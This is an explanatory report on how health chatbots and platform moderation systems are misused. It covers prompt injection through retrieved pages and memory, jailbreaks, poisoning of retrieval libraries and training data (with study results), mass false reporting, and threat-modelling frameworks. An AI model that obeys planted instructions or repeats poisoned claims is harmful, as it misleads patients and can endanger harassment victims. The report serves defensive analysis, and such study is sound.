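# How deployed question-answering and content-moderation systems can be misused in public health and online harassment

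## What are these systems, and where can they be attacked?

A question-answering system is a deployed chatbot, AI search tool or assistant that answers questions in natural language. A moderation system is the combination of classifiers, rules, user reports, reviewers and appeals that an online platform uses to decide what stays up. People misuse either system when they deliberately use or manipulate it to cause harm, for example by planting a false cure where a chatbot will find it, or by getting an innocent person's account suspended.

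Many people now ask chatbots about their health. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. It found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to work out what is causing a symptom and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found in May that 29% of US adults consult AI about health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people worldwide bring health questions to ChatGPT alone each week. The company's January figure was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

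On social platforms, software now makes most removal decisions. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to the company's transparency report, cited in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). TikTok now has 3,738 human moderators covering the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

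### Four attacker positions

An attacker seldom needs to break into either kind of system, because both take in text from strangers all day. What matters is where the attacker stands in relation to that text. Four positions are enough to sort the attacks:

- The publisher puts out content that the system later takes in, such as a web page, a scientific preprint or, on a social platform, the abusive post itself.
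- The third party inserts instructions into material that somebody else's assistant will process, such as an email or a shared document.
- The user or operator already has a legitimate place at the controls. The user types the questions, and the operator is the company that runs the product and configures it.
- The person who files reports uses a platform's complaint tools against somebody else's posts or account.

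A publisher and a third party may use the same web page for different attacks, the publisher to make the model repeat a false claim and the third party to make it carry out a command. To build a full threat model, researchers add the attacker's goal, access and knowledge to their position, along with the harm that would follow.

### From a health question to an answer

PBS News (2026) carried an Associated Press story about a 42-year-old Texan who takes weight-loss injections and asks ChatGPT instead of her doctor about any symptom she notices. Suppose someone in her situation asks whether a new stomach pain is a side effect. Products differ, but the question typically passes through the following steps.

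The user's message comes first, and the user controls it. Most users want help, but some word a request so that the model gives an answer its developers trained it to refuse, which is called a jailbreak. The message can also contain text that the user did not write. In a poll from February and March, KFF (2026) found that 41% of people who use AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes. Anyone who can alter such a document before the patient uploads it can put their own text into the conversation.

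The software then adds the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model and is usually hidden from users. An operator might use it to require a cautious tone and a reminder about emergency care. A dishonest operator could instead use it to steer patients towards a product.

Many systems next search the web or a private library for relevant documents, and the model writes its answer from them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It keeps answers current, but it also gives anyone who writes a retrievable page some influence over those answers. The publisher's main method is poisoning, which means planting false or malicious material in the data that a system retrieves from or trains on. This can take little effort. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, invented an eye disease and described it in two bogus preprints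 full of jokes, and several leading chatbots went on to present it as real, as the nursing site Nurse.org recounts in *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. Retrieved pages also let the third party attempt prompt injection, which means getting a model to follow instructions hidden in material that it should treat only as data.

Stored memory and connected records supply the personal context. In OpenAI's health feature, a US user can link Apple Health data and hospital records. ChatGPT asks permission before using them unless the user selects "always allow." The system can create memories from health conversations, but not directly from the linked records. A false statement that enters memory may affect answers weeks later, after the user has forgotten where it came from. That makes memory an attractive target for a third party, including a partner or relative with access to the patient's phone.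 The stored information can also be wrong without an attack. OpenAI warns that a medication may stay on the list after the patient has stopped taking it.

The model receives the system prompt, the question, the retrieved pages and the memories as a single sequence of text. Developers train it to give the operator's instructions more weight than a stranger's web page, but this is a learned tendency and can fail. People who publish web pages can also influence the model more slowly, through the pages that developers collect for training, which shape its answers even when it retrieves nothing.

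An output filter may check the answer before it appears. The filter is usually a second classifier or a set of rules, set by the operator, that can block or replace a draft. A user attempting a jailbreak has to get past it too. If an assistant can also take actions, the check has to cover those. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to send a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. Before ChatGPT shares this kind of information with another connected service, additional safeguards check that the sharing matches the user's request, and ChatGPT asks for confirmation for some sensitive actions.

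The remaining part of the system is the answer on the screen, which normally only one person reads. In KFF's March findings, 36% of people who use AI for health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Of those who had asked about physical health, 58% followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who had asked about mental health saw a mental health professional. Other readers may object to a false claim on a public page, but in a private chat the patient is often the only person who can catch it. KFF found that 44% of adults have little or no confidence that they can tell true from false health information from a chatbot.

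### Misuse and ordinary error

Chatbots also give bad answers when nobody is attacking them. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, has found them suggesting incorrect diagnoses, recommending unnecessary tests and inventing body parts. Such errors look the same to a patient as planted falsehoods, but they respond differently to fixes. Ordinary errors tend to become less common as models improve, and a test on a fair sample of questions can estimate how often they occur. An attacker looks for the questions on which the system is weakest and tries again after each repair, so good average accuracy gives limited reassurance. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a predefined bad outcome. They may also consider marginal risk, the harm the system adds beyond what an attacker could already do with a search engine or a fake account.

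Intent also separates misinformation from disinformation, though people often use the words interchangeably. Misinformation is false content, whatever the motive behind it, and disinformation is false content that someone makes or spreads in order to mislead. *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) observes that people share inaccurate health information online both innocently and to deceive. The same claim can be disinformation from one person and misinformation from another. If a fraudster had invented Thunström's eye disease to sell a remedy, the preprints would have been disinformation. Three researchers in India later spread misinformation when they cited the preprints in good faith in a journal article, which has since been retracted. A chatbot that repeats the claim has no motive, so whether the claim is disinformation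 depends on the intent of the people it came from.

### From an abusive post to a decision

A moderation system might receive a post that names a woman and urges readers to send her threats. A classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, scores how likely the post is to break the rules. The person who wrote the post is the publisher and can lower the score through evasion, which means altering abusive content so that the classifier passes it but people still understand it. Many newer classifiers are language models. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, testing such models after years of combining older automated detection with contracted human reviewers. A language model that reads posts could in principle also be open to prompt injection from those posts.

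The score has no effect until the platform sets a threshold for acting on it, a step that only the platform controls. Platforms commonly remove posts above a high score automatically and send those in a middle band to a person. Raising a threshold reduces false positives (harmless content treated as harmful) but increases false negatives (harmful content treated as harmless). TechRound reported that violent and graphic material on Facebook rose to roughly 0.09% in early 2025, and that Meta attributed part of the rise to adjusting its filters to reduce mistaken removals.

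Users can report posts that the classifier missed. In the second half of 2025, TikTok received 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech in the EU, covering 30,128 separate items, with a median response time of about three hours, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok Publishes First Report on EU Hate Speech Removal*. A victim or her friends may depend on reporting, but people who want to silence her can also use it. In mass reporting, they coordinate false complaints to get her posts or account removed.

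Platforms are cutting back on human review. Meta said in June 2026 that AI does 50% of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*), and it plans to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of the year (The Decoder, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*). Meta justifies the change on quality, saying its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Some of its staff dispute this. In *Guardian* interviews described in Dupré (2026), *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they say the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's error figure is an average, and it is relative to a human error rate that Meta's statement doesn't include. An average over everyday content is also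 a poor guide to performance on posts written to fool the reviewer.

The last step is appeal, which the person on the losing side of a decision can start. The European Commission counts 165 million moderation decisions that users have challenged through platforms' internal procedures since the EU's Digital Services Act took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them. Those reversals represent tens of millions of mistakes that came to light only because users complained, although the error rate across all decisions may differ from 30% because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. Meta has also trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past rulings in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Yet *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) found that appeals from wrongly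 banned Facebook and Instagram users often go to more AI. Outside bodies can do little without the evidence, and in the vast majority of account-suspension disputes, platforms do not hand over the content that an independent reviewer would need, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

### What an error rate means for a million posts

A classifier can sound accurate even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose 0.5% of 1,000,000 posts are abusive, and a classifier catches 95% of the abusive posts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 4,750 abusive posts and 19,900 others, so about 81% of its flags would be wrong.

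| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 4,750 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,650 | 975,350 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,750 of the 24,650 flags are right, about 19%. Harmless posts outnumber abusive ones by 199 to 1, so a small error rate among them outweighs a high catch rate among the abusive. In general, if *b* is the share of posts that are abusive (the base rate), *c* the share of abusive posts caught and *f* the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, the proportion of correct flags, known as precision, is

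*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Raising the threshold improves precision but lets more abusive posts through. If the stricter setting caught 80% of abusive posts and wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless ones, about two thirds of flags would be correct, but the number of missed abusive posts would rise from 250 to 1,000.

The base rate in the example is realistic for rule-breaking content overall. TikTok removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of all uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Harassment alone is rarer. Bullying made up 0.07–0.08% of the content people viewed on Facebook in early 2025, according to Meta figures reported by TechRound. If 0.08% of posts were abusive, fewer than 4% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

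Platforms publish much better figures than those in this example. TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct, as Social Media Today reported. To match that rate while still catching 4,750 abusive posts, the classifier in the example could flag only about 117 harmless posts in a million, a false-positive rate near 0.012%. Part of the gap probably comes from the threshold, since a platform can reserve automatic removal for the clearest cases. Part may also come from the type of content. TikTok's main reasons for removal were regulated goods and sensitive or mature themes, which are likely easier to recognise than harassment, where the same sentence can be a joke between friends or a threat from a stalker. EU law requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission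 explains, but a single rate for all content does not show that difference, and precision does not account for abuse the system never flagged.

Both kinds of error can harm the people involved. A false negative leaves threats against a named woman visible to people who know her, while a false positive can get her account deleted, so that she can't reply there and may also lose her record of the abuse. Zhou and colleagues chose intimate partner violence, along with vaccines and opioid use disorder, as a topic for their discussions with public health workers and people with lived experience. They describe it as a high-risk and stigmatised problem that can affect a survivor's physical safety, mental health, finances and legal position at once. A survivor may use both systems on the same day, asking a chatbot for advice and reporting her former partner's posts. He can keep trying to exploit either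 system, and he needs only one error in his favour.

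## How is a misuse threat model built, and which ones are in use?

A threat model describes an attacker and the harm that could follow. Teams write threat models because each defence works only against certain attacks. For example, blocking unvetted web pages may stop a fraudster who plants fake cures, but it won't stop an abuser who knows his partner's phone passcode.

Most threat models have seven parts, though the names vary. Take a man who organises false complaints to get his former partner's social media account removed:

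- The asset is what the defender wants to protect. Here it is her account, along with her ability to reply and her record of his threats.
- The goal is the outcome the attacker would count as success. He wants the account suspended, even if only for a week.
- Knowledge covers both the system and the victim. He may know nothing about the platform's classifier, but he remembers her old posts and can guess which ones a reviewer would misread.
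- Access means the points where he can put something into the system. He needs only an ordinary account and the report button.
- Resources are time, money, skill and helpers, such as twenty friends who will also file complaints.
- The path to harm is the chain of steps from access to damage. The complaints arrive, the platform suspends her, and her appeal takes weeks.
- Existing defences might include limits on repeat complaints, human review and a working appeals process.

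Changing one part of a threat model can remove the threat even if the other parts stay the same. For example, if a platform ignores the number of complaints about a post, an attacker gains little more from having twenty friends report it than from having one.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre at the US non-profit MITRE, recommends that teams examine the system before considering the attacker. Teams first draw a diagram of how data moves through the system and mark the components whose failure would defeat its purpose. They then brainstorm what could go wrong at each marked component, using a catalogue of known attack techniques. For a health chatbot, the diagram would run from the user's message through retrieval, memory and filters to the answer.

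### Catalogues of attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. The last final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies an attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive AI, which would include a classifier that scores posts for abuse, from generative AI, which includes chatbots.

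One threat model for generative systems distinguishes four attacker goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from using the system. An integrity violation makes the system produce output that suits the attacker, such as a recommendation for a useless remedy. A privacy compromise exposes restricted information, such as a patient's records. Misuse enablement means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's output, usually with a jailbreak.

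The capabilities correspond closely to the attacker's relationship to the system. Someone who publishes web pages may have training data control if developers collect those pages for training, or resource control if the chatbot retrieves them while running. An ordinary user has query access. Anyone who can change the model's parameters, for example after downloading them, has model control. An attacker's knowledge ranges from everything about the system, in white-box attacks, to little or nothing, in black-box attacks. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the ordinary interface. Testers use white-box attacks to see how well a defence works in the worst case.

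This scheme is precise about attackers' access and knowledge but covers little about their motives or the consequences. It treats misuse enablement "without specificity as to the particular kinds of misuse", so a jailbreak for a rude poem and one for dangerous dosing advice fall in the same category. It doesn't recommend an acceptable level of risk, on the grounds that this depends on the application, and it excludes ordinary inaccuracy and conventional hacking. Mass reporting is also outside its scope, since that exploits a complaints procedure and may involve no machine learning.

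NIST is revising the taxonomy and released a draft on 9 November. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), keeps the hierarchy of goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), it concentrates on agentic systems, which take actions as well as answer questions, and has a new index of attacks on them. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December. The change of focus matters for health assistants that can read a patient's records and pass information to other services.

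MITRE maintains the other main catalogue, ATLAS. MITRE says it draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, people who attack a system to test it. ATLAS divides an attack into tactics, which are the attacker's intermediate aims, such as getting in or avoiding detection, and techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. The September 2025 release had 15 tactics and 66 techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The May 2026 release, archived as *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics and 101 techniques.

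That release also introduced a maturity level for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Users can now filter the catalogue by these levels (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). The project has also begun to write scripts that defenders can use to rehearse attacks, and the first scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

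Developers base their own threat models on ATLAS. *Impact (AML.TA0011)*, part of OpenClaw's published threat model for an AI assistant, lists each threat's ATLAS technique, attack route, affected components, current defences, remaining risk and recommendations. One entry covers an attacker who uses prompt injection and bypasses the approval step to run commands on the user's computer.

The catalogue gives little detail on harm to people. MITRE's *External Harms* covers damage to the organisation, its users or the public. The entry for individual victims, *User Harm*, is one sentence long and gives financial and reputational harm as its examples. *Societal Harm* mentions children's exposure to vulgar content. A security team could record "user harm" for a parent who skips a child's measles vaccine after a false answer, but the catalogue would not help the team estimate how many parents would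 do so or how badly the children might suffer.

### An attacker who knows the victim

Security catalogues mostly describe strangers breaking into organisations. Harassment often comes from someone the victim has lived with, and that changes the knowledge and access parts of the model completely. Kurt Thomas and colleagues built a taxonomy around this problem in *SoK: Hate, Harassment, and the Changing Landscape of Online Abuse* (2021), drawing on more than 150 research papers about threats that range from intimate partner violence to coordinated mobs. They identify seven classes of attack:

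- toxic content, such as threats and slurs
- content leakage, such as publishing someone's address or intimate images
- overloading, in which a crowd floods the victim with messages
- false reporting, to a platform or to the emergency services
- impersonation
- surveillance
- lockout and control, in which the attacker takes over or interferes with the victim's accounts or devices

Thomas and colleagues separate these classes by what the attacker must be able to do. Some attacks require an audience, some require deceiving a third party such as a moderator, and overloading requires many participants. Surveillance and lockout usually require privileged access to a device or account. A husband may already have that access because he set up his wife's phone, although a security engineer might consider it the hardest requirement to meet.

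The taxonomy also shows a limit of moderation systems. A classifier that reads public posts may catch toxic content, but it can do nothing about a partner who reads a woman's private chatbot history, because he never posts anything. The taxonomy's main omission is a separate category for an assistant that writes the abuse, answers questions about the victim or stores what she confides, because Thomas and colleagues wrote before chatbots were in general use. Their classes still fit much of this, but an analyst has to add the assistant to the attacker's resources or to the assets at risk.

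### Estimating likelihood and added harm

A developer can't learn from any of these catalogues which attack to expect. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) proposes a way to investigate how likely bad actors are to use a system for a particular malicious purpose. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. Investigators first have to choose which purposes to examine, and they can find candidates by consulting experts, past incidents or existing taxonomies such as NIST's.

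The plausibility stage tests whether X can do Y even once. Red teams usually do this work before release. A near miss can count, because later fine-tuning or better tools might close the gap, and Goldstein and Sastry suggest that testers include a safety margin for this. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the system may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the wording or tools that would bring it out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

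Performance is how well a system does the harmful task. Researchers look at quality, robustness, cost and improvement over other methods, including a person working without AI. If a chatbot can write one persuasive lie about a vaccine, this misuse is plausible, but that matters little if a person could write an equally persuasive lie for free without it. Researchers can test performance with benchmarks or experiments with human readers, and can estimate how much the system would be worth to an attacker.

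The last stage is to look for actual misuse, using companies' own monitoring, journalism and incident databases. This evidence can show what attackers intend, which laboratory tests can't. But attackers try to hide, so the known cases may not be typical.

Goldstein and Sastry limit the framework to general-purpose systems, which excludes classifiers built only to detect abuse. They also set aside the question of which defences work. The framework fits less well when the attacker doesn't use the system directly, as when a seller plants a web page for somebody else's chatbot to find. Researchers who study "misinformation pollution", the flooding of a retrieval collection with machine-written falsehoods, have had to model such indirect attacks separately.

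A marginal-risk assessment compares the world with the system to the world without it. In *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026) used an existing six-point template to assess Aloe, a family of medical language models that they released for research. They analysed three risks: impersonation of health professionals, medical decisions without professional supervision, and access to information about dangerous substances or procedures. Their entry for impersonation is summarised below.

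| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | Someone uses the model to impersonate a health professional |
| Execution | Produce plausible medical text, hide that a machine wrote it, and use it to manipulate others |
| Malicious actors | People who want payment as fake experts; people with an interest in a particular person's care |
| Resources | Some initial trust, such as a fake clinic's web page; knowledge of the target's medical history; fast enough computing for live conversation |
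| Existing risk | People already practise medicine without training, for profit and at a cost to public health |
| Existing defences | Official registration and certification; public awareness that only certified professionals are reliable |
| Marginal risk | Easier impersonation wherever the two sides do not meet face to face |
| New defences | Classifiers that refuse impersonation requests, user authentication, limits on volume, disclaimers on AI text, face-to-face care for critical matters |
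| Uncertainty and assumptions | The risk stays within digital channels, and the model's speed limits it; faster models and voice could extend it |

The first four rows are a conventional threat model. The next three add a comparison, which guards against the common exaggeration of blaming the model for all medical fraud. The comparison also makes the weak points easy to see. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues put the profits from medical impersonation at "billions of dollars" in their summary and "millions" in the existing-risk field, with no source for either figure. The marginal-risk field has no number, so a reader learns that impersonation becomes easier but not whether it rises by 1% or doubles.

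The team tested the Aloe models and their general-purpose counterparts with ten styles of jailbreak. Attackers got unsafe responses from the two largest Aloe models in 7% and 8% of attempts, against 15% and 14% for the general-purpose versions. The smaller Llama-based Aloe model did worse than its counterpart, at 22% against 17%. These figures help in judging plausibility and perhaps performance, but they don't estimate marginal risk, because a fraudster who is refused can use another model, and any answer the fraudster does get may contain nothing that a search wouldn't have turned up.

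Authentication and volume limits can work on a hosted service, but someone who has downloaded the model can run it without either. In the entry on unsupervised decisions, the "malicious actors" are people who don't understand the model's limits. They may be harmed, but they aren't attacking anything, so people using the template can confuse misuse with ordinary error.

Language researchers can also consider misuse before there is a product to test. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use as the malicious reuse of technical or research work developed without harmful intent, and offers a short checklist that conferences can add to their existing ethics forms. The checklist grew out of a survey that 48 people completed in spring 2022, before ChatGPT. Of these, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often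 or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse.

Survey respondents named manipulation, including disinformation, as a frequent danger, along with oppression of marginalised groups and surveillance. Kaffee and colleagues built their checklist on questions respondents already asked themselves, such as "How could this tool be used for harmful purposes?" They aim it particularly at the later stages of a project, when there is a dataset or model to examine and possible harms are easier to see. The checklist is useful to someone about to publish a collection of realistic vaccine rumours, but much less useful to the operator of a live chatbot, because it was not designed to record an attacker's access, knowledge or budget. The survey was also small, and almost all its respondents were in Europe and North America.

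### A worked example: the vaccine chatbot

A hypothetical state health agency puts a vaccine chatbot on its website. Anyone can use it without logging in, and it keeps no memory between visits. It answers from the agency's pages and searches the open web for questions those pages don't cover. It handles 20,000 conversations a month.

The obvious asset to protect is the health of the people who ask questions. Zhou and colleagues found others in their focus groups, and sorted the risks into those to individuals, human-centred care, the information ecosystem and technology accountability. For the agency, this means protecting public trust in its information as well as the accuracy of each answer. Three attackers might threaten these assets.

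| | Supplement seller | Political influence group | Prankster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Sell a "vaccine detox" product | Reduce trust in vaccines and the agency | Get a shocking screenshot |
| Knowledge | Search marketing; what the chatbot answers when tested | The same, plus which rumours are spreading | Jailbreaks that other people have shared |
| Access | Web pages the chatbot may retrieve | Web pages and the chat box; with effort, a staff login | The chat box |
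| Resources | A small budget, topped up by sales | Staff, money and months of patience | A free evening |
| Path to harm | The chatbot recommends the product, and a patient buys it or delays care | The chatbot repeats a false safety claim, and a parent refuses a vaccine | The chatbot writes something absurd, and the screenshot spreads |
| Existing defences | Ranking of sources, output filter | Ranking of sources, output filter, login security | Refusal training, output filter |

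To rank them, the agency needs to estimate how often each would succeed. The following numbers are invented. The seller targets questions about "recovering" from a vaccine, which make up 1% of conversations. Few reputable pages discuss the subject, so his page changes the answer 30% of the time, giving 60 bad answers a month. The influence group targets questions about vaccine safety, which make up 20% of conversations. It competes with the agency's own pages and succeeds only 1% of the time, giving 40 bad answers a month. The prankster affects only his own answers.

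The agency could then subtract the people who would have seen and believed the same claim anyway. Perhaps three quarters of the seller's victims would have found his advertisement through a search engine. People who ask a health agency about safety want an official answer, so perhaps only one in eight of the influence group's victims would have believed the rumour elsewhere. That leaves 15 victims a month for the seller and 35 for the group.

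Finally, the agency could turn off web search and let the chatbot read only an approved library. Neither attacker could then reach it through planted web pages, but the influence group might still steal a staff login and alter a document. If there is a 5% chance of this each year, and the false text spoils half of the roughly 400 safety conversations held in the three days before someone notices, the expected number of bad answers is 0.05 × 200, or 10 a year.

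| Bad answers to other people, per year | Seller | Influence group | Prankster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web, all bad answers | 720 | 480 | 0 |
| Open web, only those the chatbot adds | 180 | 420 | 0 |
| Approved library only, all bad answers | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The seller ranks above the influence group on the raw count, but below it once the agency counts only added harm. Severity could also reverse the raw-count ranking. If the seller's customers only waste money, 720 bad purchases may matter less than 480 false safety claims. If he tells them to take his product instead of a vaccine, he moves back up the ranking.

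Motive can change the ranking just as sharply. If the influence group stops trying to persuade parents and tries to make the agency look incompetent, it needs only one absurd screenshot, which it can get through the chat box with the prankster's methods. The approved library then offers much less protection, and the zeros in the last column become misleading because they count only the answers that other people receive in the chatbot. The group has the staff and money to show the screenshot to a million people. If the agency had dismissed the prankster as harmless, it would have left the same methods open to a more dangerous attacker.

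### What is possible, and what is likely and new

The example shows a disagreement about what threat modelling should focus on. Security frameworks list what an attacker could do, while marginal-risk assessments consider what an attacker probably will do and how much harm the system adds. In practice the two overlap. MITRE's maturity levels separate laboratory results from real incidents, and Goldstein and Sastry include improvement over existing methods in their performance stage. But one real incident is enough for an ATLAS technique to be labelled "realized", so the label doesn't show how often the technique is used or how much harm it adds.

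Those who start from possibility can point out that an attack's likelihood depends on the defences, whereas a flood's is roughly fixed. An attacker who finds one route closed looks for another, and may choose a route because the defenders thought it improbable. New systems have no incident record, and the records for older ones omit attackers who were never detected. Vassilev and colleagues add that most defences for machine learning rest on evidence that they seem to work, without a proof of security, so a newly discovered technique can defeat a defence with a good history. A full list of possible attacks also helps designers find easy structural fixes. The vaccine agency could turn off open web search without deciding whether the seller or the influence group was the greater threat.

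A threat model needs to ask which misuses are likely and new because no agency has the budget to address every possible one. Goldstein and Sastry describe the possible malicious uses of general-purpose systems as almost endless. Restrictions also harm some people. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend steering people who want a diagnosis towards professionals, but they acknowledge that in much of the world the alternative to a medical chatbot may be no advice at all, and say that the risk needs reassessment there. A list of possible harms doesn't show this problem because it leaves out what people would do without the system. That comparison also matters in policy, where people cite malicious use to argue for restricting access to models, regulating them or halting their development. Such arguments are weak if the harm would have happened anyway.

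Marginal risk, however, can stay low while total harm grows. If every chatbot on the market gives the same dangerous advice, each adds almost nothing to what is already available, and every developer can truthfully report a low marginal risk. The result also depends on the baseline, which the developer often chooses. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues assessed their own models, and Goldstein and Sastry warn that employees who test for a company may have an incentive to downplay risks.

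A list of possible misuses therefore seems the better guide to design, where closing a route to misuse is often easy and missing one can do serious harm. Decisions that take something useful away from patients need the marginal comparison, with a baseline that outsiders can check. The agency could remove web search based on the list alone, but before shutting down the chatbot, it would need to know where users would take those 20,000 conversations a month instead.

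## Can planted false information change health answers?

The supplement seller in the vaccine example changes an answer only if the system retrieves his page and the model then relies on it over other information. His success rate is the chance that the page is retrieved multiplied by the chance that the model relies on it once retrieved. If the system retrieves his page for 60% of the questions he targets, and the model repeats his claim in half of those cases, he changes 30% of the answers, which was his success rate in the example.

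### Planted documents in a search collection

The threat model for this attack comes largely from Pan and colleagues' *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023). They imagined someone using a language model to write false articles and publishing them where a question-answering system will search. To simulate this, they used 1,500 general questions, to be answered from 21 million short Wikipedia passages, and 1,534 questions about COVID-19, to be answered from 3.3 million news passages. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote one false document per question. The fake passages made up at most about 0.02% of the Wikipedia collection and 0.1% of the news collection. Each document cost one to four cents at the time, so all the COVID-19 fakes together would have cost $15 to $61.

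Pan and colleagues tested four systems, pairing each of two retrievers with each of two models that read the retrieved passages. One retriever matched keywords, and the other compared meanings using representations learned from data. In relative terms, accuracy fell by 14–54% with the meaning-based retriever and by 20–87% with the keyword retriever. In the worst COVID-19 case, the share of correct answers dropped from 33% to 9%.

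| Fall in correct answers | Deliberate fakes, meaning-based retriever | Deliberate fakes, keyword retriever | Unintended errors, either retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 14–39% | 20–87% | 0–6% |
| COVID-19 news | 18–54% | 20–74% | 15–39% |

The last column comes from documents that GPT-3.5 wrote when the team asked it only for background on each question, without supplying a false claim. The model had much less knowledge of 2020 news than of Wikipedia subjects, and in some tests its unintentional errors did nearly as much damage as deliberate falsehoods.

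The most harmful documents just repeated the false answer and made no attempt to look like an article, yet the keyword retriever placed at least one such passage in its top ten for 94% of the COVID-19 questions. A human reader would probably have noticed something wrong with these passages, but fakes that imitated ordinary articles were much harder to spot. Three students who tried to tell them from real Wikipedia passages were right 57% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%.

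With the meaning-based retriever, real news articles that GPT-3.5 had lightly edited to include a falsehood reached the top ten for 40% of COVID-19 questions, compared with 19% for articles it had written from scratch. But the edited articles reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy less, by 25% instead of 33%. Perhaps the true details left in an edited article made the false detail less prominent.

Answers to the COVID-19 questions were generally easier to corrupt because the news collection contained less evidence for the right answers. The meaning-based retriever found a passage with the right answer among its top 100 for 58% of these questions, compared with 83% of the general ones. The first such passage ranked about eighteenth on average, rather than eighth. A false page about a new outbreak would have a similar advantage because it would compete with few accurate pages.

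The experiment favored the attacker in some ways. The attacker knew the exact wording of every question, and neither retriever took a publisher's reputation into account, as a web search engine might. The systems were also weak by current standards, answering at most a third of COVID-19 questions correctly before any poisoning. The figures measure the loss of correct answers, not how often the systems gave the attacker's chosen answer.

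In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who lacks the first of these advantages because he doesn't know what users will ask. They studied systems that take a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, retrieve similar images with their written reports, and answer from those. The attacker adds 40 altered entries to the library, under 1% of its contents. They ran the attack on five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5.

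Obvious medical errors tended to fail in this setting because the models had enough medical knowledge to correct them or refuse to answer. Clinically plausible errors were more successful. On yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 90% to 78%. On a second set, it fell only from 38% to 37%. GPT-4o scored 67% on the first set with no library, so on average it was still more accurate with the poisoned library than without one.

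The attacker in this study has to get entries into a medical image library and obtain a sample of similar material to work from, so a website alone would not be enough. That would be difficult with a hospital's private archive but easier with a library that takes in public datasets.

### False claims in training data

Poisoning a model's training data takes longer than planting a page for it to retrieve, and is harder to reverse. The false text has to be online when a crawler copies the site, get past the developer's filters, and make up enough of the training data on the subject to affect the model's answers. A claim learned in training has no link for a suspicious reader to check, whereas a retrieved page may have one. The developer also cannot delete the claim from a finished model the way a search engine can drop a page.

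In the main medical experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues planted false medical text in the Pile, a widely used public training dataset, and examined the resulting models. Even a small amount of false text could produce a model that might endanger patients, according to the summary *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) from AHRQ, the US government's healthcare-quality agency.

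Researchers used AI to write 150,000 false articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In one test, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, the word fragments a model reads, with vaccine misinformation. This took about 2,000 articles, or 0.001% of the data, and increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at that level of poisoning. The 4.8% increase is the more useful figure because models also make mistakes when nobody has tampered with their training data. The poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on unrelated medical subjects.

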